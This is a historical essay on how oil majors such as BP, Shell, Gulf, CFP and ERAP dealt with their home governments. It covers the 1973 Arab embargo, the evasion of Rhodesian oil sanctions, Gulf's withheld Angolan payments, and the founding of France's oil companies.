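Heath wanted the oil but did not want to be seen taking it from other countries. If he had signed an order to cut supplies to West Germany and Japan, BP could have told both governments that it had no choice, and they would have complained to London. Without an order, BP would have had to break its contracts on its own authority and face the lawsuits and reprisals alone.

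Drake offered to follow a written instruction that he probably knew Heath could not risk giving, so it is not quite accurate to call this disobedience. Nobody can say whether BP would have obeyed if Heath had put the instruction in writing.

The Arab producers wanted Britain to have its oil, so it is also odd to describe BP as having sided with them. Prince Fahd, a senior Saudi royal, told London in a message approved by King Faisal that the Saudi cuts would not apply to Britain. On 29 October Heath complained to colleagues that BP was about to "defy the intentions of the producer states". BP was resisting both its largest shareholder and the governments that controlled much of its oil, mainly for the sake of customers in other countries, whose governments could also hurt it.

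### What Heath got, and what he could threaten

BP did make one secret concession. On 25 October Drake told officials that he had diverted between 800,000 and one million tons of crude oil to Britain, about three days' supply. Kuwait had banned exports to the Netherlands, which gave BP some oil to redirect. Under the companies' own rules, that oil should have gone into the common pool. Drake asked the officials to keep the diversion strictly confidential and said it had cost BP about £3 million.

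If Drake's figure was honest, this is better evidence of BP's loyalty than anything its chairman said at Chequers. BP gave up money and took a risk because its home government had asked it to, though the amount was small and the company insisted on secrecy. Heath nonetheless wrote in his memoirs that the oilmen had refused "to take any action whatever" to help their country, which was untrue of Drake.

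At the meeting on 29 October, Heath suggested that the government's director on BP's board might have to intervene. But the director had only a veto, which the government had never used and which could not make BP send the tankers Heath needed to Britain.

Lord Rothschild, the head of Heath's policy staff, asked why France could be tough with the companies when Britain could not. The French government set each company's share of the French market and threatened to shut out BP and Shell if they did not deliver their full amounts. The threat was credible because other companies wanted the business. Britain had left its own market open, so it had no shares to take away.

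Britain did have leverage in the North Sea, where BP and Shell both wanted drilling rights. The Cabinet secretary, John Hunt, thought the "most potent threat" would be to take more of the revenue from North Sea oil and control where the companies sent the oil. One of Rothschild's own staff, J. R. Guinness, objected that Britain wanted BP and Shell to win a large share of the new licenses. Punishing them there would have meant giving foreign companies a larger part of Britain's oil.

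The government was also causing some of the shortage. It kept oil prices so low that fuel oil cost about half as much in Britain as in France or West Germany, and smaller companies were sending their products to the Continent. Drake repeatedly asked ministers to let prices rise. They hesitated because more expensive oil would make coal more competitive, which would strengthen the miners' case for higher wages.

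Shell came under pressure too. Lord Carrington, the new energy minister, attacked the company for refusing to favor Britain, and Rothschild argued fiercely against his former employers. The dispute became public after Shell's Dutch chairman, Gerry Wagner, said on television that oil companies could not take on the public responsibility of choosing between countries. A London newspaper ran the headline "The Dutch are getting British oil". On 5 December Geoffrey Chandler of Shell told the BBC that any other policy would be "suicide" for an international company.

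By then some British officials had stopped expecting much from either firm. A government paper of 30 November described a "divergence of interest" between Britain and the international oil companies. According to the paper, BP was the only one the government could control, and closer control would damage BP's international standing. Ministers tried instead to buy oil directly from Saudi Arabia and Iran, but they still needed an oil company to transport and refine it. They asked BP, which was unenthusiastic but agreed to help.

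### How the companies shared the shortage

The companies adopted this policy, which they called "equal misery", partly because the consuming countries' governments had not agreed on an alternative. Before the crisis, these governments had discussed an emergency plan for sharing oil but disagreed about how to calculate each country's share. The United States, which produced much of its own oil, wanted to count only imports, while Japan, which imported nearly all of its oil, wanted to count each economy's overall needs.

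Dividing an oil shortage in proportion to imports gives very different results from dividing it in proportion to consumption. Suppose two countries each use 100 barrels a day, and one produces 65 of them at home while the other imports everything. If both lose 10 percent of their imports, the first loses 3.5 barrels and the second loses 10. If they instead share the same 13.5-barrel loss in proportion to consumption, each loses 6.75.

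Exxon worked out its allocations in a Manhattan skyscraper, using a computer system called Logics that tracked 500 tankers between 65 countries. When Sampson asked a manager there whether he had felt that he was ruling the world, the manager replied, "No, the world was ruling us." Exxon's regional presidents flew to New York to complain that headquarters was treating their regions unfairly.

The companies could obey the ban and still supply the countries it named, because they also had non-Arab oil. Suppose a company sells 100 barrels a day, 60 Arab and 40 non-Arab. The Dutch normally buy 30 and its other customers buy 70. The Arab producers ban sales to the Dutch and cut production, which leaves the company with 50 Arab barrels and 90 in all. It then cuts every customer's supply by 10 percent, sending the Dutch 27 non-Arab barrels and the others 63, made up of the 50 Arab barrels and the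 remaining 13 non-Arab ones.

Shell did much the same on a large scale, trebling its deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubling those from Iran, which had not joined the embargo. As a result, the Dutch were no shorter of oil than anyone else. This account comes from a paper that Shell's Dutch company gave to the Dutch parliament in 1975, and Shell had good reason to look fair to both of its home countries. Hellema and colleagues could not check the companies' own records because the companies denied them access.

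The Dutch had expected much worse. By early estimates, the ban covered about 70 percent of the oil that reached Rotterdam, which also supplied refineries and customers in neighboring countries. Tankers from the Gulf took about six weeks to arrive, so at the end of October the prime minister, Joop den Uyl, could still tell parliament that imports had not fallen by a single ton. By then the companies were cutting supplies across Europe by about 15 percent. The Dutch government aimed to reduce domestic consumption by 10 percent and banned driving on Sundays from 4 November.

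Kuiken puts the loss at about 4.4 million barrels a day, or 9 percent of the oil available outside the communist countries. If the shortage had been shared equally, each of these countries would have lost about 9 percent. Britain's shortfall in November and December was no more than 10 percent, and officials expected 7 percent for January and February. Heath was angry, but Britain's shortfall was about average.

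American imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day before the embargo to 18,000 in February 1974. But the country's total oil supply fell by only 7.4 percent, because it still had its own wells and other suppliers. The companies replaced surprisingly little of the lost Arab oil. Imports from Iran rose by 200,000 barrels a day, about a sixth of the loss. Sampson thinks Exxon and the other majors did not dare to favor their own country.

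He also writes that the United States lost a rather larger share of its total supply than other countries did. That is hard to reconcile with Britain's 10 percent, though the figures probably cover different months and use different baselines. Either way, the companies don't seem to have followed the American rule of counting only imports. If they had, the United States would have lost a much smaller share of its total supply than countries that imported all their oil.

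Many Americans suspected that the companies were sending oil to Europe and Japan that should have come to the United States. Time's *SUPPLY* reported that company heads would not admit to unusually large diversions. American rules required companies with crude oil to sell some of it to rivals that had less, and a spokesman for Phillips Petroleum said that several large companies were holding back imports for this reason. The incentive was real, since a company gains little by importing an extra cargo if it must sell part of it to a competitor, though Phillips, as an oil company, had an interest in changing the rules.

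The French government claimed that France faced no crisis, since Arab leaders had promised it a full supply, and it told the companies to deliver one. Japan had less political protection but more money. In early November McFadzean predicted that in a scramble for oil Europe would be served last, and Britain last within Europe. Later that month Shell warned British officials that Japan and West Germany had not yet used their full economic power to buy up scarce oil, but would be tempted to if Britain got more than its share. The bidding soon grew frantic anyway, and a Japanese firm paid $22.60 a barrel for a shipment of Nigerian oil, more than four times the posted price.

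### Did the companies defeat the embargo?

Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who testified to the Church subcommittee in July 1974, found that in the Netherlands the companies had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". An oil executive made a broader claim to Sampson, saying "We saved the world from being dictated to".

Stobaugh's judgment is fair if the intent was to make the Dutch suffer more than their neighbors. But the Arab governments also wanted to change other countries' policies on Israel, and they had some success. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community issued a joint statement calling for Israel to withdraw from the territories it had occupied in 1967. The Arab producers rewarded them by cancelling the cut in Europe's supply planned for December. The companies could move a shortage from one country to another, but they could not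 make up for the oil that Aramco was helping to keep in the ground.

Drake thought that spreading the shortage would eventually make the oil weapon useless. He told British officials on 7 November that the only hope was to show the Arabs that they were hurting the whole world, including their friends. He said the producers had cast "friendly" status over Britain and France "like a fly, which we had snapped up". His argument was reasonable, but spreading the shortage was also the safest course for BP.

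Stobaugh also told the subcommittee that the Saudis could enforce their embargo more easily because their oil went through just the four firms that owned Aramco. These firms carried much of the oil themselves and stood to lose an enormous concession if they cheated. If the Saudis had sold to a hundred buyers with independently owned tankers, they would have struggled to find out where their oil ended up.

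Because a few companies handled so much of the world's oil, they could keep Saudi oil out of Rotterdam and New York, and they could also send Nigerian or Iranian oil there instead. With a hundred buyers, some Saudi oil would have reached the embargoed countries, but nobody could have divided the shortage evenly. Chandler, a Shell executive, later argued that smaller companies and state-owned ones would have fought each other for supplies. He was defending his own industry, but the bidding for Nigerian oil that winter supports his argument.

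The production cut did not depend on Saudi Arabia dealing with only four companies. A government can tell whoever operates its wells to pump less, as Libya did with Occidental in 1970. The cut caused most of the shortage, so the Saudis would probably have had most of their leverage even if a hundred firms had bought their oil.

The companies also avoided the hardest choice because the Arab governments eased their restrictions on Europe by the end of 1973 and lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. If the cuts had kept growing, the majors would have had to leave Europe seriously short of oil or send it Venezuelan oil that would otherwise have gone to Americans. Sharing the shortage equally was easier to defend because no country was very short.

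Exxon made $2.5 billion in 1973, which Sampson calls the largest annual profit any corporation had ever earned. Higher crude prices had raised the value of the oil it already held. Critics also seized on its third-quarter profits, which were 80 percent higher than a year earlier, although that quarter had ended before the war began.

Opinion polls found that Americans blamed the oil companies more than the Arabs. Drivers who waited an hour for gasoline saw signs that read Exxon, Mobil or Texaco, and Sampson thinks they would have been angrier if the signs had said Saudi oil. State Department officials had valued the companies as buffers, but now the companies were shielding the Arab governments from the American public.

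## Rhodesian sanctions and the Angolan civil war

In October 1973, while Edward Heath was demanding more oil for Britain, subsidiaries of BP and Shell were helping to supply Rhodesia, a British colony in rebellion. Britain had banned oil sales to Rhodesia in 1965, and its navy was still patrolling the coast of Mozambique to enforce the ban. In late 1975 the State Department pressed the American company Gulf Oil to stop paying the Angolan movement that controlled Gulf's wells, and the company agreed.

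### Oil sanctions and the Beira patrol

Rhodesia's white minority government, led by Ian Smith, declared independence on 11 November 1965 to avoid rule by the African majority. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, had ruled out force, and on 17 December he banned oil sales to Rhodesia. The next month he told other Commonwealth leaders that the rebellion would end "within a matter of weeks, rather than months", according to *Submission to British Government Inquiry on Allegations of Sanctions-Busting* (1977), a paper by two British campaign groups, the Haslemere Group and the Anti-Apartheid Movement.

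Wilson had some reason for optimism. Rhodesia had no coast, and its only refinery got its crude oil through a 186-mile pipeline from Beira, a port in Mozambique, which was then a Portuguese colony. David Owen (1978), a later foreign secretary, told Parliament that no crude reached the refinery after the end of December. In April 1966 the UN Security Council authorized Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira, and the navy patrolled there until Portugal left Mozambique in June 1975.

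But Rhodesia could import petrol and diesel instead of crude oil. Ships carried these products from South African refineries to Lourenço Marques, another port in Mozambique, and trains took them on to Rhodesia. Portugal and South Africa refused to apply sanctions. In the same debate as Owen, Harold Wilson (1978) said that the Beira patrol had taken five frigates and that a patrol off Lourenço Marques would have needed 17 more.

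Even a second patrol might have failed, because South Africa could have met Rhodesia's needs with 8 percent of its own oil supply. Rhodesia needed about 400,000 tons a year and South Africa 5 million. To prevent this, Britain would have had to restrict oil to South Africa, where British companies had large investments. Successive British governments refused to risk an economic confrontation with South Africa unless other Western countries joined in. Ministers considered and rejected a naval blockade of Lourenço Marques in July 1967 and again in March 1968.

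The British government wanted to keep oil out of Rhodesia but cared more about avoiding a fight with the country letting the oil through. Owen argued that the Beira patrol was still worthwhile because it closed the quickest and cheapest route, and because ending it would have amounted to recognizing Smith's government.

### The exchange with Total

Shell and BP together controlled about half of the Rhodesian market. Mobil, Caltex and Total, a French company whose parent was partly state-owned, shared the rest. After 1965 the companies' Rhodesian subsidiaries kept selling fuel under the direction of Smith's government, and the parent companies said they no longer controlled them.

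The parents could not say this about their subsidiaries in South Africa and Mozambique, whose products reached Rhodesia through middlemen. The campaigners named Freight Services as the main middleman that Shell and BP used. Another company in the chain, Shell Mozambique, was a particular problem because it was registered in Britain, so British sanctions law applied to it directly.

Shell and BP dealt with this problem by arranging for Total to supply Rhodesia and compensating Total with oil in South Africa. Suppose Shell Mozambique had been selling 100 tons a week to a middleman who sent it to Rhodesia, while Total sold 100 tons a week to garages in Johannesburg. After the exchange, Total sells its 100 tons to the middleman, and Shell and BP give Total 100 tons for the garages. Each company still sells as much oil, and Rhodesia still receives as much. But Shell Mozambique no longer sells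 to the middleman, so Shell and BP can say that no British company is supplying Rhodesia.

Owen later dated the start of the exchange to 1967, in a recollection published by The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site. Shell had described it to British officials by early 1968. The exchange lapsed in 1971, and the British companies apparently went back to supplying Rhodesia directly. Nobody seems to have told their London offices until 1974.

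In 1970 Esso, Exxon's name abroad, offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a large discount, according to a memorandum by a BP employee in South Africa that Owen cited. The Rhodesians declined, probably because they felt safer with several suppliers. If the memorandum is accurate, Shell and BP could have pulled out without causing a shortage in Rhodesia. That weakens the claim that they kept Smith in power, but it does not excuse them for supplying him.

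### What officials and ministers knew

The British government mostly blamed the French until near the end of 1967, when it began to suspect the British companies. In February 1968 a Shell executive named Francis met officials of the ministry responsible for oil. Shell's note of the meeting was explicit about the deal with Total, but the note that went to the Foreign Office was not.

Perhaps an official heard about the exchange and left it out of the record, or perhaps Francis wrote down more than he had said. Wilson's account, which relies partly on newspaper extracts from a book about the affair, does not settle the question. He told Parliament that Francis "did not tell the Ministry", but he also said that an official received "much more detail" in May 1968, which suggests the ministry already had some. According to the oil companies' record, the view in May was that neither they nor the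 government would want to be "too much involved with the details".

On 5 March 1968, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was satisfied that British oil companies "themselves are not supplying oil to Rhodesia". Ten days later, a letter to Prime Minister Harold Wilson's office said that much of Rhodesia's oil came from products that French, British and American companies had delivered to Lourenço Marques, in Mozambique. Wilson read the letter and ticked it. In 1978 he said he had taken it to mean that dishonest dealers were reselling the companies' oil.

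On 6 February 1969 the chairmen of Shell and BP met George Thomson, a Cabinet minister who had earlier been responsible for relations with Rhodesia, and told him about the exchange. The Foreign Office sent a copy of its note of the meeting to the prime minister's office, but did not mark it as important or address it to Wilson. When the Cabinet discussed sanctions a month later, nobody mentioned it.

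Wilson said that no record showed he had seen the note at the time, and that he first learned of the traffic in April 1978. He argued that if anyone had understood the note, the foreign secretary would have come to him at once and the attorney general would have acted. Thomson said on television that he had told Wilson that British oil was reaching Rhodesia. The March 1968 letter supports Thomson on this point but does not mention the exchange.

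Both men had reputations to protect. It is plausible that Wilson didn't know about the exchange, since a busy prime minister's office can easily overlook an unmarked note, and he asked Parliament to publish the Cabinet papers that could have proved him wrong. It is harder to believe that nobody in the government understood, because at least one minister and several officials heard about the exchange from the companies and did nothing to stop it.

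### The Bingham inquiry

The story came out slowly and mostly without the government's help. In June 1976 an American church group published *The Oil Conspiracy*, which described how Rhodesia got its oil and how Mobil's South African subsidiary used middlemen. A British report on Shell and BP followed in March 1977. The British company Lonrho, which owned most of the Beira pipeline that sanctions had left idle, was suing the oil companies. Tiny Rowland, who ran Lonrho, also had documents that he said proved the case against them.

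In April 1977 Owen announced an official inquiry led by the lawyer Thomas Bingham. The *Report on the supply of petroleum and petroleum products to Rhodesia* (Bingham and Gray, 1978) appeared that September. It confirmed the exchange with Total and reported that the companies had told the government about it. It also found that the London offices had learned in 1974 that the exchange had lapsed but had not passed this on. Bingham and Gray warned against assuming that the London headquarters had known everything at the time, since some facts emerged only during the inquiry.

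In September 1976 the British government told the UN that it accepted assurances from Shell and BP that neither they nor any company in which they had an interest had supplied Rhodesia, directly or with others. By then the companies' London offices had known for about two years that the exchange with Total had lapsed. The executives who gave the assurances may not have known this, but at best the companies had not checked what they were telling their government.

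Under a newer arrangement, South Africa's state oil company took over in 1976 the sales that the Shell and BP subsidiaries had been making to Rhodesia's buying agents. In return, the subsidiaries got more customers in South Africa, under a formula based on how much they had previously sold to Rhodesia. They therefore still benefited from the trade after they had stopped supplying it. In autumn 1977 Shell and BP passed on to Owen their subsidiaries' assurances that they were not concerned in the trade "directly or indirectly". The arrangement was still in force when Bingham finished his report.

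Owen told Parliament that this was incompatible with the spirit of the assurances, and possibly with the letter. The companies said they had ended it. Owen sent the details to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who was already considering the report. He also sent evidence that a British-registered BP company had made three sales of naphtha, a petroleum product, to South Africa's state oil company or its presumed agents in 1978.

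The Director eventually decided not to prosecute. A trial would have been awkward for the government, because the companies could have called as witnesses the officials and the minister who had known about the exchange. The law was also complicated. The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Memorandum on Oil Sanctions and Rhodesia* (1978) treated the report as proof that Shell and BP had broken UN sanctions. But a year earlier, the movement and its partner had seen no evidence that either company had broken the main British sanctions order as the courts interpreted it.

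### The defense from South African law

The companies' main defense was that their South African subsidiaries had to obey South African law. Mobil's headquarters said its subsidiary could not cut off the middlemen because of laws on "conditional selling" and official secrets. If a supplier may not make a sale conditional on where the oil ends up, it cannot refuse a customer who will send it to Rhodesia. The subsidiaries of Shell and BP worked under the same laws, and the secrecy law made it dangerous for their local managers to tell London what such customers were doing.

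The Haslemere Group and Anti-Apartheid Movement doubted that South Africa would enforce these laws against large oil companies. They pointed out that the parent companies in London owned the subsidiaries outright and could replace their directors. This was true, but the new directors would have faced the same laws, and the campaigners themselves warned that revealing even a small part of the trade could bring a long prison sentence. The companies could have escaped the conflict entirely only by leaving South Africa, where they had a large refinery in Durban.

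The defense is much weaker for Shell Mozambique, a British-registered company operating in a Portuguese colony. When its legal position in Britain became embarrassing, Shell and BP found another company to supply Rhodesia instead. South Africa had no reason to object, because Rhodesia still got its oil. Although South African law made it hard for the companies to stop the trade, it did not require them to hide their part in it from London.

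### Permission and deceit

Between 1968 and 1971, the British government in effect gave the exchange its quiet permission. Officials and a minister learned of it, did not object, and let Parliament go on believing that the British companies were not involved. The government could say, truthfully in a narrow sense, that British oil was not going to Rhodesia, and it avoided a confrontation with South Africa.

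But permission covers only what the government knows about. The government did not know that the companies had started supplying Rhodesia directly again in 1971, or that they later profited from a market-sharing deal. The companies were deceiving their government once their London offices learned this and kept it from ministers. An open refusal, like the one Heath met at Chequers, would at least have let ministers decide what to do next.

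The companies had good commercial reasons to make the exchange whatever ministers wanted, since they lost no sales by it and kept their business in South Africa. The exchange therefore also doesn't show that they were serving British policy while it lasted. An order to give up some of their South African business would have tested that. According to Wilson, a legal order to stop might have led the companies to leave South Africa, but the government never issued one.

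The state's ownership of BP made surprisingly little difference. The government's stake rose to 68 percent in January 1975, when it took over BP shares from Burmah Oil, a British company that needed rescuing. The government had promised in 1914 not to interfere in BP's business except on foreign policy, which clearly included enforcing sanctions. One of the two government directors, the trade unionist Tom Jackson, reportedly raised Rhodesia at a board meeting in March 1977, two days after the campaigners published their report on Shell and BP.

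The government was also short of people who could check the companies' claims. Wilson recalled that the ministry had three under-secretaries and five assistant secretaries for all its oil work, and that one of them took a job at BP in 1970.

British taxpayers funded nine years of naval patrols while oil reached Rhodesia by other routes, but the harm to Rhodesians was far greater. Owen said that the failure of sanctions had encouraged the armed struggle against Smith's government, and that nearly 4,000 people had died inside Rhodesia in 1978 alone. Shell and BP were not to blame for all of this, because South Africa could have kept Rhodesia supplied without them, but their conduct helped to hide how badly the embargo was failing.

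### Gulf Oil and the war in Angola

In Angola, the US government wanted something much simpler from Gulf Oil. The company began exploring off Cabinda, a province of what was then a Portuguese colony, in 1957. By 1975 it was pumping up to 150,000 barrels a day there and paying the territorial government about $10 a barrel in taxes and royalties, according to Time's *Oil Strange Bedfellows*. At 150,000 barrels a day, those payments would come to almost $550 million a year.

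As Portugal prepared to leave, three movements fought for control of Angola. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA), while the United States secretly aided its two rivals, the FNLA and UNITA. The MPLA held Luanda, the capital, and Cabinda. When Angola became independent in November 1975, the MPLA declared itself the government and its rivals announced another. The United States recognized neither, as White House press guidance in the Ford Library's *Angola* (1975) shows.

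Gulf had kept paying its taxes. In September and October it sent $116 million to the Banco de Angola in Luanda, to the same official who had collected the money for the Portuguese and who turned out to be working for the MPLA. That was more than three times the $33 million the CIA had spent or authorized for the MPLA's opponents.

State Department officials talked with Gulf for several months. Around the end of the year, Gulf announced that it would put the next $125 million it owed into escrow, with $95 million due on 31 December and $30 million in mid-January. Gulf would release the money, with interest, once Angola had a government "recognized by the world community". It also shut down production until the war ended.

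The Multinational Monitor (1981), an American magazine about large companies, reported that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had personally persuaded Gulf to withhold the money. Neither magazine quotes his request or a State Department order, so it is unclear whether Kissinger threatened Gulf or just asked.

The timing suggests why the money mattered so much. On 19 December the Senate had voted to cut off covert aid to the MPLA's rivals. The administration could no longer easily fund those rivals, but it could still try to reduce the MPLA's income. But the talks with Gulf had started well before the vote, so Kissinger had not turned to the company only because Congress had stopped him.

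The State Department was also using another company, the aircraft maker Boeing, to put pressure on the MPLA. It wrote talking points for a Boeing representative to use with an MPLA official, including the warning that "no government can plan reconstruction in post-war Angola without American and Western help", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *U.S. Involvement in Civil War in Angola* (1976). Kissinger told the senators in a written answer that the department had meant the MPLA to understand that a Soviet-dominated government would find it harder to get Western technology.

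### Was Gulf obeying?

Gulf said that it did not want to support either side in a civil war and that the fighting had made production impossible anyway. The Multinational Monitor also attributes the shutdown of the wells to the war. If that is right, Gulf would have stopped pumping without any request from Washington, so we can infer little from the shutdown about its obedience.

The withheld payments are better evidence. Gulf had paid the MPLA's man in the autumn without apparent difficulty, and it stopped after pressure from its home government. It did have a commercial reason for caution. With two rival governments in the country, it might have paid one and later found that it owed the same taxes to the other. An escrow account protected Gulf against that, but withholding the money could anger the movement that already held its wells, and Time wrote that Angola might well expropriate them.

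So Gulf probably acted as an instrument of the American government, though at a modest cost. It owed the $125 million in tax no matter who received it, and it could pump the oil later. The Angolan government lost more, because oil was its largest source of revenue and the war had left it desperate for income.

It is also unclear whether Gulf was obeying the whole American government. Both houses of Congress had voted overwhelmingly against military aid to the MPLA's rivals. Senator Dick Clark, who led the hearings, asked Kissinger how successful a foreign policy could be with "neither congressional nor public support". But Congress had not told Gulf to keep paying the MPLA, so the company did not face conflicting orders. Shell and BP had a harder problem, because their subsidiaries could not obey both British policy and South African law.

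### Gulf returns

The suspension lasted only a few months. By late February 1976 a newspaper report in Papers Past described an "important reversal" in American policy toward Angola. State Department officials tended to play down the idea that this was a first step toward diplomatic relations, though one added that only Kissinger could say. The officials said the only firm decision was that Washington would not recognize the MPLA before Zaire and Zambia did. In March the MPLA government negotiated the release of the blocked money, and about a month later Gulf began pumping again.

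Gulf defended dealing with the MPLA by arguing that it owed taxes to the government of the country where it produced oil and should not choose that government itself. It had paid the Portuguese on the same basis. This argument suited Gulf because it let the company work with whoever controlled Cabinda. But Gulf had also promised to wait for a government that the world recognized, and it returned to Angola before the United States recognized one.

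Gulf's relations with the new government led to Cuban forces protecting the American company's installations in Cabinda in the early 1980s, as Singh and Raman describe in *Intervention, influence, and resources*. The United States had earlier tried to keep the MPLA from winning, partly because Cuba was helping it.

Gulf also came under pressure from shareholders, according to Multinational Monitor's *Gulf Fights South African Pressure Over Angola Oil Operations* (1982). In the early 1970s, some objected to its payments to the Portuguese colonial authorities. By 1982, a lobbying group that owned ten Gulf shares was objecting to the company's operations in independent Angola. The group worked for the official South Africa had appointed to run neighboring Namibia.

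## The French companies CFP and Elf

At the end of the First World War, France got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had no large oil company of its own. French governments later founded two. The Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP), now TotalEnergies, raised its initial capital from private investors and joined the Anglo-American majors in Iraq. ERAP, which became Elf, began as a state-owned company and competed with the majors. In 1967 ERAP agreed to look for oil on Iraqi land that CFP and its partners still claimed.

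### Why France founded CFP

At San Remo in April 1920, Britain agreed that France should have the German quarter share of the Turkish Petroleum Company, later renamed the Iraq Petroleum Company (IPC). In return, France would let oil pipelines to the Mediterranean cross the territory it controlled. But no French company was ready to take up the share. French oil firms stored and sold oil but did not refine it or run a large field, and the Treasury was paying to rebuild the regions the war had destroyed.

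According to Pelletier (2020), in *D'une guerre à l'autre*, French banks had money, but the two most interested in oil worked closely with foreign companies, the Banque de l'Union Parisienne with Royal Dutch Shell and Paribas with Standard Oil of New Jersey. In 1920 the Banque de l'Union Parisienne and Shell set up a company to take over the German share. *Total SA*, a company history, gives Shell 51 percent of it. According to a 1921 Foreign Ministry note cited by Pelletier, which is probably more reliable, Shell started with 60 percent and came down to 49. With either stake, a foreign major would have had a large say over oil that France had won by treaty.

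France had also just learned how vulnerable it was to quarrels between the majors. After the war, the government extended its oil import monopoly in a way that favored Shell. American companies retaliated by suspending deliveries, and Shell had too few tankers and too little oil to make up the shortfall.

Raymond Poincaré, the prime minister, decided that France needed its own oil company and asked Ernest Mercier, an electricity executive who had managed Paribas's oil interests in Romania, to organize it. In a letter that *Le transport maritime d'hydrocarbures* dates to 20 September 1923, Poincaré wrote that the government wanted "a tool capable of carrying out a national oil policy". The company was to be "essentially French" and "completely independent". The government would approve its directors and could give it tasks, and the state would pay fair compensation if these lost money.

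Few governments have written down so clearly what they wanted from an oil company, and Poincaré even offered to pay for obedience. He didn't specify in his letter whom the company should be independent of, though he probably meant the foreign majors. Mercier soon had to defend its independence from the French state too.

### How the state came to own 35 percent

When CFP began in March 1924, the French state owned none of it. Poincaré had asked French banks and refiners for the capital, according to *From the Jaws of Defeat*, a study of France, the United States and Middle Eastern oil. Many of these banks and refiners had ties to foreign majors, so the founders spread the shares as widely as possible to prevent any one major from controlling the company. Petrini is therefore wrong to suggest that the state held its 35 percent stake from the start.

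The state first agreed to buy 25 percent of CFP in a convention of 19 March 1929, according to *Total Compagnie Française des Pétroles*. Parliament argued over it for two years. The socialists, led by Léon Blum, wanted much more state control, while the right thought the plan already went too far. The commerce minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, believed parliament would accept nothing less than 51 percent. Mercier objected that a company the state dominated would be bad at defending its rights against its partners in Iraq.

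Mercier wanted to limit the state's share to 25 percent of the capital and 35 percent of the votes, but he gave way. The Chamber of Deputies approved 35 percent of the capital and 40 percent of the votes on 27 March 1931, and the Senate agreed on 1 July. The new convention strengthened the government's commissioners in the company and gave the state priority in foreign, naval and military matters. These powers were close to those the British Treasury had reserved for itself at Anglo-Persian in 1914.

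In exchange, the state gave up half of its share in CFP's profits. It also helped CFP set up a refining subsidiary and required every importer to buy up to a quarter of its needs from that refinery. If Shell's French business sold 100 tons of petrol a month, it might have to buy 25 of them from CFP, even if it could have supplied them itself. CFP could therefore sell its products across France without first building its own network of filling stations.

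Petrini writes that CFP operated in practice as a purely private company, and he quotes the historian Samir Saul as saying that it had no monopoly and followed competitive market rules. The company history on the TotalEnergies website also calls it private. That description is fair for CFP's management but less so for its position in France, where the law guaranteed it customers. By 1939 CFP supplied half of the country's oil imports.

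### Mercier and the pipeline from Iraq

In 1927 and 1928, before the state owned any shares, Mercier fought for a pipeline route that the French government wanted. IPC had found a great deal of oil at Kirkuk, in northern Iraq, and needed a pipeline to the Mediterranean. The British government wanted the pipeline and a railway to end at Haifa, in British-run Palestine. CFP preferred Tripoli, a closer and cheaper destination on the coast of French-run Syria and Lebanon.

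Mercier complained to IPC's chairman, John Cadman, that Cadman had let the British government change a draft agreement with Iraq for "essentially political" reasons. But Mercier himself planned to win over the American partners by presenting the French route as a purely financial proposal, although the French Foreign Ministry had recognized its strategic value early on.

CFP would have wanted the cheaper route whatever the French government thought, so this dispute is weak evidence that the company was serving the state. Pelletier finds that the government was often more rigid than the company's managers, who had to keep working with their British partners. IPC eventually built one line to each port.

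### Why France founded a second company

CFP owned only 23.75 percent of IPC and could not decide on its own how much oil IPC produced. The other owners had plenty of oil elsewhere and reason to keep Iraq's off the market. IPC limited production to fields covering about half of one percent of the country, according to a book excerpt published by Global Policy Forum. CFP was also a junior partner in the Iranian consortium of 1954, with a small share.

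CFP was still useful to Paris. *La Compagnie française des pétroles au Moyen-Orient* (Wursthorn, 2017) describes the company as being at the forefront of the French presence in the Middle East in the 1950s. But CFP could hardly compete with the majors' system, because it made its money within it.

The French state founded the Régie Autonome des Pétroles in 1939 to exploit gas in southwestern France, according to *Elf Aquitaine SA*, and after the war a state oil bureau paid for exploration in France and its colonies. In January 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government merged the two into ERAP, which it owned outright, to compete with the majors and make France less dependent on them. Pierre Guillaumat, a former defense minister and longtime follower of de Gaulle, ran the new group, which soon sold its petrol under the name Elf.

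ERAP had few wells outside the old French empire, so it offered host governments better terms than the majors did. Time reported that in Iran, ERAP agreed to search 85,000 square miles as a contractor instead of holding a concession. Under such contracts, the host country owned the oil, and the foreign company earned the right to buy some of it on good terms. Exxon and BP could not easily make the same offer, because every government that had granted them a concession would have asked for the same terms.

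### ERAP and CFP in Iraq

In 1961 the Iraqi government took back all of IPC's concession except the areas where the company was already producing. The most valuable loss was North Rumaila, a field in the south where IPC's Basra affiliate had drilled successful wells but not yet begun to export. IPC never accepted the decision, because its largest owners feared that doing so would lead other host governments to take back land too.

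The Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 turned Iraqi opinion further against Britain and the United States and made France, whose president had criticized Israel, a welcome partner. In October CFP sent a delegation to Baghdad and offered to develop North Rumaila without the other owners of IPC. Iraq rejected the offer and in November made an agreement with ERAP. ERAP would work on behalf of Iraq's national oil company, exploring other land in southern Iraq that the government had taken from IPC, and could buy part of any oil it found at an attractive price.

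The French state held 35 percent of CFP, which held 23.75 percent of IPC, so it indirectly owned about 8 percent of the consortium whose claims it was now ignoring. IPC might have sued ERAP in France, but it did not. Denney (1969), in *Iraq*, a US State Department memorandum, explains that IPC held back because all its large owners refined and sold oil in France, where the government's power to regulate gave it a "life-and-death hold" over their business. Denney thought the French government would almost certainly retaliate against any attempt to stop ERAP.

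CFP was a partner of the majors, but its visit to Baghdad shows that it too was ready to abandon them if the terms were good enough. ERAP simply had less to lose by ignoring IPC's claims, and the government had given it the job of finding oil outside the majors' control.

ERAP took a different view of expropriation when its own property was at stake. On 24 February 1971, after sixteen months of talks, Algeria took a majority stake in the French oil companies on its soil and all of the gas fields and pipelines (Grimaud, *Le conflit pétrolier franco-algérien*, 1972). ERAP and CFP went to court over the oil. According to *Documents on Iran and Iraq, 1969–1972*, a collection of American government papers, such lawsuits prevented Algeria from selling much of what it had taken.

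### The French exception of 1972

On 1 June 1972 Iraq nationalized IPC itself. American officials thought Iraq could produce the oil but would have trouble finding buyers, because IPC's owners controlled so much of the world market and would try to scare off other Western companies. Iran had faced the same problem in 1951. Iraq needed at least one large customer that would buy anyway, and it turned to France.

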